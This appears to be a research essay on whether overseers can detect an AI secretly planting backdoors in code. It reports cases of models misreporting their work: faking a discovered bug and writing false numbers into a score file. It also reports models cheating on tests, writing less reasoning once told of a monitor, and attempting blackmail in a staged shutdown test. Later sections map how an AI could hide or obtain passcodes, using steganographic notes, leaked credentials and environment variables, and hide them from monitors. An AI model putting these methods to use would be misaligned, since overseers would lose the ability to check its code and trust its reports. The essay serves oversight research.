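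Astra sometimes wrote less of its reasoning down even when it wasn't told to hide anything. When OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system as an exercise, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. After OpenAI mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote less, with no reasoning for some attacks, and the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every one, because an attack on a decoy is easy to recognise. Mentioning the monitor made no clear difference in a test where Astra deliberately answered questions wrongly.

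The results were very different when the secret task required a lot of thought. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly during programming work and hide the answers in its code. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to the full record detected the secret work every time. We would expect this from the argument about layers if the model can't disguise its working as text about something else, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can. The monitor had an advantage, though, because it was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics.

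The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, although monitors that also see its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits to how far they improve their models until they have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

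A clean chain of thought is therefore stronger evidence against some backdoors than others. If the AI would have needed thousands of tokens to design the backdoor, and the overseer has the whole record and can follow it, the absence of any such reasoning is real evidence of innocence. Whether a cryptographic backdoor needs that much written reasoning depends partly on whether a model can compute a hash without writing it out. A wrong comparison sign needs none, because the AI can choose it while generating a single token. Any record of why it chose that sign would be in the activations.

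## Does seeing every activation help if nobody can read them?

Whoever runs an AI can record all its activations. If each of 100 layers produces 10,000 numbers per token, writing a program of 10,000 tokens produces 10 billion numbers, which would fit on a laptop. An overseer who has the weights, the inputs and the random coins doesn't need to store them, because rerunning the AI produces them again. The overseer can therefore see every number in principle, but understanding what they mean is difficult. If the AI knew that "less than or equal to" was wrong when it wrote it, some of those 10 billion numbers should reflect this, but there are no labels to show which ones.

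### Which programs have readable traces?

When Christiano wrote about informed oversight in 2016, he thought a trace would reveal what an agent knew only for some classes of computation. His counterexample was an obfuscated program. Anyone with such a program and its input can produce the trace by running it, so the trace contains nothing they couldn't have computed from the code. If they can't feasibly understand the code, the trace won't help.

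The same is true of an AI. In the recovery program, the trace of the author's work was useful because it contained the passcode $s$, which the finished program did not. But the overseer can compute the AI's trace from its weights, prompt and coins, so the trace can't reveal anything that the overseer couldn't feasibly extract from those. The trace helps only if the AI belongs to a class of models that the overseer can understand. Decision trees are one such class, because the trace of a tree is a short list of questions and answers. The agents in Christiano's toy model are another, if all their secrets lie in their queries to the oracle.

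Christiano later clarified that the overseer needs to learn the facts the model knows, which takes less than fully understanding what the model does. His example was linear regression, a standard method of fitting a simple formula to data. Running the method is much easier than working out a good formula by hand, yet the result probably doesn't "know" anything that its user doesn't. In the case of the comparison sign, the overseer doesn't need to learn how the network parses code, only whether it registered that the program would read one item too many.

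Christiano pointed out that a model may have learned something from complicated patterns in its training data, so an overseer who watches everything that goes into and out of the model might still not see why an innocent-looking action will cause trouble.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is the clearest example of how someone can watch an entire computation without learning what it is about. It lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A hospital could use it to have an outside company analyse patient records that the company can't read.

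One simple scheme encrypts a single bit at a time. The secret key is a large odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit $m$, the user picks a large random number $q$ and a small random number $r$, and computes

$$c = pq + 2r + m.$$

Someone who has $p$ can divide $c$ by it to get the remainder $2r+m$, which is odd if the bit $m$ is 1 and even if $m$ is 0.

Take $p=1{,}001$. With $q=37$ and $r=4$, the bit 1 becomes $37{,}037+8+1=37{,}046$. With $q=52$ and $r=3$, the same bit becomes 52,059. A computer without the key can add these two numbers to get 89,105, or multiply them to get 1,928,577,714. The key's owner divides both results by 1,001. The sum leaves a remainder of 16, which is even, so it encrypts 0. The product leaves 63, which is odd, so it encrypts 1. Adding the encrypted numbers computes whether the two bits differ, and multiplying them computes whether both are 1. These two operations and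 the constant 1 are enough to build any computation on bits.

The remainders grow with every step. Multiplying the product by itself would turn 63 into 3,969, which is larger than 1,001, and decryption would then give the wrong answer. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way around this. The user supplies an encrypted copy of the key, and the computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with a small remainder, so the computation can continue as long as necessary.

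Anyone could find a key as short as 1,001 by trial and error. Cryptographers believe that with long enough numbers, nobody can efficiently tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1. A watcher then sees every number and every operation but learns none of the underlying bits. To keep the operations from revealing the program, the user can encrypt the program too and have the computer run a general-purpose interpreter on it, so that the steps look the same for every program of a given size.

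Suppose the dishonest author of the recovery program is an AI that handles $s$ only in encrypted form and computes its hash under encryption. An overseer who hashes every number in the trace and compares the results with $c$ will find nothing, because $s$ never appears unencrypted. The AI must still decrypt the hash before it can write $c$ into the program, so it needs somewhere to keep the key. If it could do this without exposing the key, the overseer would gain nothing by looking beyond the code, because cryptography would hide $s$ in the AI's activations as well as in the program.

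Transformers can run cryptographic computations of some kinds, as Andis Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 by building cryptographic circuits into them by hand.

### Turning an activation into a list of words

Nobody designs an ordinary language model's circuits by hand. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and earns high scores, and neither goal directly rewards scrambling the activations. Whether people can read those activations is an empirical question.

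The most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studied several of Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, turns the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

At the top of the network, the model multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to lower layers. This often gives nonsense, because lower layers store information in a different format. The Jacobian lens first translates the format. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The researchers calculate how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would affect the final layer at that token and at later ones, and average the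 result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Apart from a rescaling step, the word scores are then $W_U J_\ell h_{\ell,t}$. The averaging picks out words that an activation tends to produce across many contexts, rather than its effect in a single context.

A word on the list might still have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations to see how the output changed. In one example, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, swaps produced the answer that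 matched the new word 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens can also follow a calculation. Asked for $(4+17)\times2+7$, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing out any steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If the calculation had been encrypted, the lens would not have shown these values. The method also works outside Anthropic. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

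### Signs of deception while writing code

In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. When it failed, it decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another session, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. These are individual cases in which the transcript already reveals what the model did, so they don't measure how reliable the method is.

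In a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Half of the requests mentioned no tests that the model could cheat on. They made each answer start with the word "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the lens's top ten. These words were common in the cheating model for both kinds of request, including one for a program to check credit card numbers, and almost absent in a comparison model without that training.

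The signal appeared even on requests where there was nothing to cheat on, so it would give an overseer reason to distrust the model without showing which line of a program to distrust. It was also already strong in an early version of the model that had studied documents about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for it. The words may therefore partly reflect what the model had read, rather than a plan to deceive. Later safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it. Similarly, the model stopped misbehaving in chat-like tests but continued to do so in longer coding tasks.

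The lens can also reveal that a model suspects a test. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. When the researchers removed the components for such words, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13. An overseer could use this to find out whether an AI behaves well in tests only because it knows it is being tested.

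### Facts that the model uses but the lens doesn't show

The part of the activations that the lens can read accounts for at most a tenth of their total variation, but it affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. In 90 questions with an unstated middle step, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of that step into a part the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from influencing the readable part.

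Other computations bypass the readable part. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. To break its lines in the right places, the model has to track how many characters it has written. The lens showed no numbers, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer. The model had the information in both cases, but it appeared in the lens only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

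A deliberate bug could resemble the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without using the part that the lens reads. They don't claim that watching this part is enough, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

The lens can also show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and there is no token for a 128-bit passcode. The lens might show "secret" or "password" while an AI handles $s$, but the overseer needs the digits of $s$ to check whether they hash to $c$. A list of words also doesn't show how they are connected. If "overflow" and "hidden" both appear, the AI might be hiding an overflow or looking for a hidden one. The lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network's layers and at some positions in later layers.

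### Searching without knowing the answer

When the researchers counted words such as "fake" and "trick", they already knew what they had trained the model to do, but an overseer with a new AI doesn't know what it has learned to do. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this harder task with a blind audit. They taught a model that the programs that score AI answers have certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it.

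*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, according to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the research group FAR.AI. This suggests that access to a model's internals helps, but the evidence comes from a single model, and only one team lacked that access.

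Gurnee and colleagues later tried their lens on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among its top 25, even on unrelated prompts. They never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens didn't find them in the trained model. But unlike the original teams, the researchers knew which two words to look for.

AuditBench repeats the blind test on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave $14\times2\times2=56$ models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.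 It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if at least one was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second AI to generate many varied prompts, without looking inside the model, and the most successful raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped only with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with no extra tool.

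One reason is that the agent often failed to use what the tools found. One behaviour was to write code that passes the test cases without solving the problem. A tool that splits activations into recognisable features found some related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. An auditor stronger than Haiku 4.5 might have followed up on the clue.

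In other cases, activations gave the agent the hint it needed. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when someone mentioned specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, in 8 with the tool that splits activations into features, and in 14 with one that describes activations in words. Even here, two of the tools that only generated prompts did slightly better, with 15 each.

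Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly recognisable part of its activations, while a problem that develops throughout training might be more spread out. The benchmark also tests for general tendencies, but an AI that plants one backdoor in one program might show none when an auditor talks to it about something else.

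### Descriptions in full sentences

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Earlier systems answered only narrow questions, such as what a model believes about its user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training an oracle on a much wider range of tasks so that it can answer questions unlike those in its training. An overseer could then point to the token where the AI wrote the comparison sign and ask whether the AI expected that sign to cause an error.

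The answer may be fluent but wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites the developers of one oracle, who acknowledge that it often answers even when its confidence is low. The oracle also tends to overstate its confidence when asked how sure it is. A better approach is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree. This removes some invented answers, but an oracle can make the same mistake every time.

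More training can make an oracle worse at reading a model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) fine-tuned oracles on activations from models that play a guessing game with a secret word. Some of the oracles developed blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading these models. An overseer who adapts an oracle to one AI therefore needs to retest it, ideally on secrets the overseer has planted.

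*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to turn an activation into a written description and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, which penalizes descriptions that leave out a lot of information. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and according to the paper, agents with the tool could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data.

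A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, though. The two models are trained together, so they could in principle develop wording that the second model decodes correctly and a person misunderstands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read as plausible and became more informative during training. Gurnee and colleagues consider such methods more expressive than their own lens because they can describe relationships as well as single words. They also consider them more compute-intensive and more likely to produce false details.

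### Probes for lies

A linear probe tests a model for a single property. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers.

FAR.AI argues that deception should leave something for a probe to find. A model could learn to answer "no" automatically when asked whether it is misaligned. But to deceive people only when it won't get caught, or to invent plausible excuses, it probably has to keep track of both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it, and its output may reveal neither. FAR.AI demonstrated such concealment with a model that slipped the word "incidentally" into every answer about physics. The model denied having a hidden goal however hard the questioner pressed, and admitted it only after receiving a password.

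A probe is also too simple to collude with the AI, because it is a weighted sum with no goals of its own. By contrast, FAR.AI trained another model to judge whether answers were dangerous, and it judged accurately until it was given its own instructions for making biological weapons, which it declared safe.

A linear probe also misses information the network stores in a more complicated form. It may learn the wrong thing from its examples, such as a nervous tone that happened to accompany the lies, and then fail on new material. FAR.AI considers this problem under-explored and calls for tests on much larger and more varied data.

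Lie detectors are also hard to apply to a backdoor in code, because they judge statements and a comparison sign isn't one. The overseer could instead write an answer for the AI, such as "Yes, this program does only what you asked for", and check whether the detector flags it as a lie. FAR.AI suggests a similar test but says it is still unclear whether detectors work on words the model didn't choose.

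Even an imperfect probe could save a lot of work. Suppose it catches a deliberate bug nine times out of ten and mistakenly flags one in 1,000 other lines. In a program of 10,000 lines with one deliberate bug, the overseer would usually have about 11 lines to examine instead of 10,000. But the probe would also flag about ten lines in a program of the same size with no deliberate bug, so a flag alone couldn't prove sabotage.

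### Training against the reader

Rewarding an AI for activations that look honest carries the same risk as grading its chain of thought, because the AI may learn to hide its deception instead of stopping. Activations might seem even easier to change than a chain of thought, since the AI doesn't have to keep them readable.

FAR.AI expects the opposite in ordinary reinforcement learning. The model needs its internal representations to do its work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. Training also usually puts less pressure on activations than on output. FAR.AI says its experiments found surprisingly little adaptation to probes, though it acknowledges some earlier work suggests otherwise. It remains unclear how well any of these readers hold up under sustained pressure.

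In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only to stop confessing in words, but tools that use activations still became less useful. This suggests that a developer can end up with a model that is harder to read even without using those tools' results in training.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

Homomorphic encryption rules out a method that could read every possible network, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to read the networks that training produces. The experiments show that some of what happens in them is readable, including intermediate results that the model never writes down. However, the experiments cover a limited number of models and behaviours, so they can't rule out that a particular AI has a part nobody can read.

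An AI that wanted to become unreadable would face an obstacle that a human cryptographer does not, because it doesn't set its own weights. Unless it can influence its training, it has to hide its thoughts by controlling its activations while it works. Gurnee and colleagues tested this control by asking Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copied the sentence perfectly, but in nearly every trial the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five at some point. In most trials, "damn" or a word like "failed" did too. Milder instructions to ignore the concept worked better, but it still appeared more often than when nobody had mentioned it.

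The part of the network that the lens reads also seems to hold little information at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present there at any one time. It also had trouble solving a multi-step sum silently while thinking about something else. An AI that had to plan a complicated backdoor in this part of the network while writing an ordinary program might struggle to do both.

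These limits may not last. Models also had little control over their chain of thought in early 2026, but GPT-6 Astra had far more six months later. Nobody has shown a similar increase for activations, though the suppression test used a model from 2025.

A suspicious reading is useful because the overseer can follow it up. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens can show a model noticing a bug in code it is reading. If the lens showed the AI noticing the wrong comparison sign while writing it, and the AI left the error in without mentioning it, the overseer would have good reason to reject the program. A blank reading is much harder to interpret, because the AI might have made an honest mistake or known about the error in a form the lens can't read.

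## Could a misaligned AI hold a hidden key?

The dishonest programmer who wrote the recovery program needs a passcode $s$ that nobody else can guess. A human attacker can easily draw 128 random bits, write them down somewhere safe, and type them in later. An AI would have to obtain, keep and use the passcode on the overseer's computers.

An AI's knowledge is either in its network's weights or in its context, the text it is currently processing. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) calls the first global knowledge and the second local knowledge. A key gets into the weights during training, and into the context from saved notes, random numbers drawn during the work, or the outside world.

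### A string in the weights

The overseer has a copy of every weight, so the AI can't withhold a key stored in its weights the way a company can withhold one from its client. But the overseer may not know which weights hold the key or how to read them.

The simplest way for a string to get into the weights is memorisation. If the same 16-character string appears in many training documents, training adjusts the weights each time to make the model a little more likely to continue it correctly. Eventually the model can recite the whole string.

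A string that the model memorised this way is also in the training data, where the overseer can look for it. Suppose the data contain 10 trillion tokens, or about 40 trillion characters, and a 16-character passcode could start at any of them. A graphics chip that computes a billion hashes a second could hash every candidate and compare it with $c$ in about 11 hours. The passcode therefore gives only about 45 bits of protection against someone who has the data, although 16 characters can encode 128 bits.

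This search fails if the AI builds its passcode from two memorised strings, because there are about $1.6\times10^{27}$ pairs to try. But the AI then has to combine the strings while it works, so the passcode is somewhere in the trace. The overseer also needs to keep the model's own answers from reinforcement learning, as well as the documents that people wrote, because the model learns from those answers and they could contain the string too.

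### Training as the adversary

The AI's own weights could also hide a backdoor. Nobody would have planted it on purpose, so ARC treats the training process as the adversary in its analogy with deceptive alignment. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as exact as the construction in its impossibility proof. Ordinary training has no step that draws a key, punctures it or obfuscates the result.

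ARC finds a looser version much more plausible. A trained network could behave differently in some rare situation, and people might fail to find out why because they understand so little of what happens in any trained network. No theorem guarantees that such a network will stay unreadable, but an overseer who can't read it now could still miss the behavior.

The trigger would probably be different too. ARC expects it to depend on the model's own careful reasoning, for instance about whether it is still in training. An AI like this only has to detect something about its situation. It has no key, so an overseer who searched the weights for a random string would find nothing.

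This undermines the defence from ARC's game that trains a new model on samples of the suspect function's answers, because that defence relies on a random trigger. ARC also points out that the new model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one.

The overseer can observe the training, which ARC compares to giving the defender the attacker's key $K$. The comparison is loose because the attacker in the proof draws $K$ in a single step, and a record of that step is all the defender needs. Training might instead build up a hidden behaviour through millions of small adjustments, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

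### What gradient descent fails to learn

Learning theory gives some support to the view that training won't produce exact cryptographic constructions. The standard test case is the parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret set of positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. If the input has 128 bits, a little more than 128 random examples are enough to work out the secret positions with algebra, because each example gives one equation.

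Gradient descent instead improves a model in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the average error, but with parities there is almost no such direction to find. If two secrets differ in even one position, their answers agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that is right about 127 of the 128 positions is therefore no more accurate than a coin flip, so its error doesn't show that it is close.

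Memorising a string is much easier than learning a parity because the training data contain the secret itself, whereas examples of a parity contain only the answers that the secret produces. A model that has learned the first five characters of a string predicts the text better than one that has learned four.

Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that any method that learns only from averages over many examples needs exponentially many of them for some parity, but this left open whether a particular parity, chosen in advance, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that it is, for networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent with a little random noise. The number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of positions in the secret. The network is big enough to represent the function, which takes only one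 more unit than the secret has positions, but training doesn't find the right weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for random secrets when gradient descent has some noise or a limited memory.

Functions from modern cryptography are harder still. In *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, Takhanov (2025) calculates how much the gradient varies from one secret to another for Learning With Errors, a close relative of the problem that protects the tampered matrix of Goldwasser and colleagues. At the sizes that real encryption uses, the variance is about $10^{-800}$, so the gradient typically changes by about $10^{-400}$. The smallest positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can store is about $5\times10^{-324}$, so in practice the computer would take the same training step whatever the secret was.

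These results have limits. Takhanov's estimate assumes uniformly random inputs, and the gradient can reveal much more when the inputs come from a narrow range. Some recent attacks on this kind of encryption exploit this. Shoshani and Shamir point out that gradient descent can learn parities if the network is contrived enough, with a starting setup that already does the algebra. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that gradient descent can imitate any method of learning from examples if the arithmetic is precise enough. Ordinary training starts from random weights and rounds its numbers coarsely, so neither of these last two exceptions seems likely to arise by accident.

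Training data that include the intermediate steps are a more realistic exception. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes small Transformers trained to compute the parity of a whole input. Models trained only on final answers were right 66% of the time for 8-bit inputs and 50% for longer ones. Models trained on written steps were always right, even at 256 bits, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers erased the steps. Another group wrote no steps but had a training target for each one, and 15 of 18 runs succeeded.

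*Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer Transformer can learn a hidden parity function from written steps and then learn to give the answer without writing them. So someone who knows a key could train a model to compute a function that depends on it, and the finished model might not write out its steps. But the training data would have to include those steps, and the overseer could find them there.

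### Keeping a key after the session ends

A language model's weights don't change while it works on a task. So if the AI picks a random passcode while writing the recovery program, it loses the passcode when the session ends unless a copy survives somewhere, such as in a file, a saved note, a message to someone outside, or a transcript that developers later use for training.

Notes are the easiest of these to check because the overseer can read them. Hashing every string in them as a candidate for $s$ takes almost no time.

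The AI could try to hide the passcode in notes that look innocent. Motwani and colleagues list what two agents must already share to hide messages in ordinary text. The simplest methods need only an agreed code, such as particular word choices, but a monitor may notice the pattern. Methods with a security proof also need public keys, a shared random number generator, or a shared one-time pad (a random key as long as the message). To hide one key for a later copy of itself, the AI would therefore already need something else that both copies know and the overseer doesn't. Copies of a model do share their weights, but the overseer has those as well. (The agents in Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's theorem start with no shared secret, but they can hide only from an auditor who doesn't have their random numbers.)

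Language models also leak secrets they have been told to keep. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number, told them never to reveal it, and then asked for help with unrelated tasks. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then trained small language models to guess the number from the answers to the unrelated tasks. With the best choice of prompts, they recovered every two-digit number they tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

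Fairoze and colleagues suggest that models reveal a number by avoiding it. Stricter instructions made this worse. With a one-line instruction, the guesser got about 5% of Opus's digits right, which is below chance, but with a long confidentiality policy it got 64%.

Recovering a real key this way would be much harder. For two of the models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, guesses were no better than chance on numbers with four or more digits. With eight digits, the best guesser got 41% of the digits right, and a 128-bit passcode has up to 39 digits. The guesser also has to be given the secret's length, and it learns from many examples of the same model protecting a known number. An AI might not avoid its own key in the same way that it avoids a number it has been told to protect.

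### Random strings that a model writes

A passcode is useless to the AI if other people can guess it, and language models are bad at choosing at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. For numbers from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of cases. Models from five other families also picked certain numbers disproportionately often.

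The same model could accurately describe the distribution it was supposed to draw from. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes the problem worse. In one openly documented family of models, each stage of this training moved the answers further from the requested distribution.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* how an opponent can exploit this predictability. They told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random. If the choice were uniform, an attacker would get past the guard 75% of the time. The models chose so unevenly that an attacker who had studied their habits could succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Changing the temperature setting did not solve the problem.

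AI-generated passwords have the same weakness. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. It got only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. Irregular estimates that these passwords contain about 27 bits of randomness, compared with 98 for a truly random string of the same length. For a password from GPT-5.2, it estimates 20 bits instead of 120. Both estimates are rough, since the first rests on 50 passwords and the second on a single response.

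If the AI had made up $s$ in this way, the overseer could run the same model many times, hash each output and compare the results with $c$. Twenty bits correspond to about a million guesses and 27 bits to about 134 million, which an ordinary computer can check in under a minute. For Opus, a single guess of the most common password would be right about a third of the time.

An AI could still produce a strong key despite this weakness. The characters in GPT-5.2's password averaged about one bit each, so a few hundred characters of similar text could contain 128 bits. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a method in which a model first writes a long random-looking string and then derives its choice from it. It also reports that, in one study, raw strings from the best language model passed fewer than a third of a standard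 set of randomness tests, while Python's ordinary generators passed over 87%.

An AI that uses its own text as a source of randomness leaves that text in the record. As Gu and colleagues note, the random draw happens outside the model, so any fresh randomness the AI can use must come from tokens it has already written or read. An overseer who has the weights and the full text, including the chain of thought, can recompute every activation that could contain $s$, even without the seed, but recognising $s$ in those activations is still difficult.

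Coding agents can also get strong random numbers from a tool. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but often made one up when asked to "suggest" one. An agent that runs the generator and reads the result leaves the key in its tool log. If the key never leaves the tool, the AI doesn't have it and still has to arrange for someone to keep it.

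The overseer has to search the whole record, because the string in the chain of thought may differ from the one the AI uses. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote one password in its reasoning and gave the user another.

### Secrets that are already lying around

An AI may not need to make a key if it can find one. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub pages in 2025. More than 24,000 secrets were in configuration files for MCP, a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools, and 2,117 of those were valid. In many systems, the agent and the programs it starts can also read the passwords and access tokens of the people it works for.

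The AI could write a program that accepts an existing access token as its passcode. A stolen secret like this can be strong, because a proper random number generator may have made it. The AI would not have to generate a random number itself, and it might not even have to save the token if it expected to find it in the same place later.

The overseer can list the secrets within the AI's reach and hash each one. However, a record of what the model read may be incomplete. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes several ways secrets leak that ordinary scanners miss. A secret can be part of written instructions, or a program can print it into the model's context. It can also pass from program to program in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system gives software when it starts. Then a script written by the AI could use the secret without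 it ever appearing in the model's context. The overseer could prevent this by running the AI in a sandbox that contains no real credentials.

### Computing SHA-256 without writing

The dishonest author also has to turn $s$ into $c$. SHA-256 processes an input of this length in 64 rounds. It keeps eight 32-bit numbers, and each round computes two new ones and shifts the other six along. Each round needs the results of the one before, so nobody knows how to do them all at once.

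By a simple count of steps, a 100-layer model could just manage this in one pass if each layer completed a whole round. But a round includes seven additions of 32-bit numbers and other operations on their bits. If each round took four layers, the model would get through 25 rounds and then have to write down its eight numbers, or 256 bits, before it could continue. A token holds less than 18 bits, so this would take at least 15 tokens. The model would have to write down its numbers twice to complete all 64 rounds.

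A monitor might overlook 30 tokens, and a looped model might not need to write them at all. With four loops per token, the same model would have enough steps for 100 rounds. AISI measured large gains in GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning, so it would be unwise to rely on this limit.

Learning the calculation may be the stronger obstacle. One wrong bit in an early round makes the whole result wrong, and computing 64 rounds exactly would do little to help a network predict ordinary text. The results on parities suggest that training on inputs and their hashes wouldn't teach it the calculation either. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into Transformers by hand. Training on worked examples that show the intermediate steps might be another way, but those examples would again be in the data.

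To compute a hash, a current model would in practice write out the steps or use a tool. Writing out the steps takes at least 1,024 hexadecimal digits, because each of the 64 rounds produces two new numbers that together take 16 digits, not counting intermediate sums. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can run simple pseudorandom generators in their written reasoning if they have the code and a seed, but can fail when the calculation is more complicated. With a tool, the AI needs only one line of code, but the log contains the command, its input and its output.

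There are two ways around this obstacle. One is for the AI to use a string $s$ whose hash $c$ it has memorised, so that it can write $c$ without computing anything. This is possible because the hashes of common words and test phrases are widely available online. But the overseer can search the training data for $c$ as well as for $s$, and anyone else who knows the phrase could open the recovery mode.

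The AI could also choose a function that is easier to compute. Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz showed in 2004 that, under standard assumptions, there are one-way functions in which each output bit depends on only four input bits. A network would need very few layers to compute one. But the program would then contain an unusual function where a reader expects SHA-256.

Someone also has to use the key. If a later copy of the AI enters the passcode, $s$ appears in what it writes or in what it sends to the program. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is harder to use, because the attacker has to compute a new signature for every input, which takes far longer than computing a hash. An AI would almost certainly need a tool to trigger this backdoor.

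### Backdoors whose key the AI doesn't hold

All these obstacles apply to an AI that has to know a secret, but an AI could also write a backdoor that only someone else can use. It could include another party's verification key in the program and make the program obey any command with a matching signature. The AI would never learn the signing key, so a search of its weights, notes and activations would not find it.

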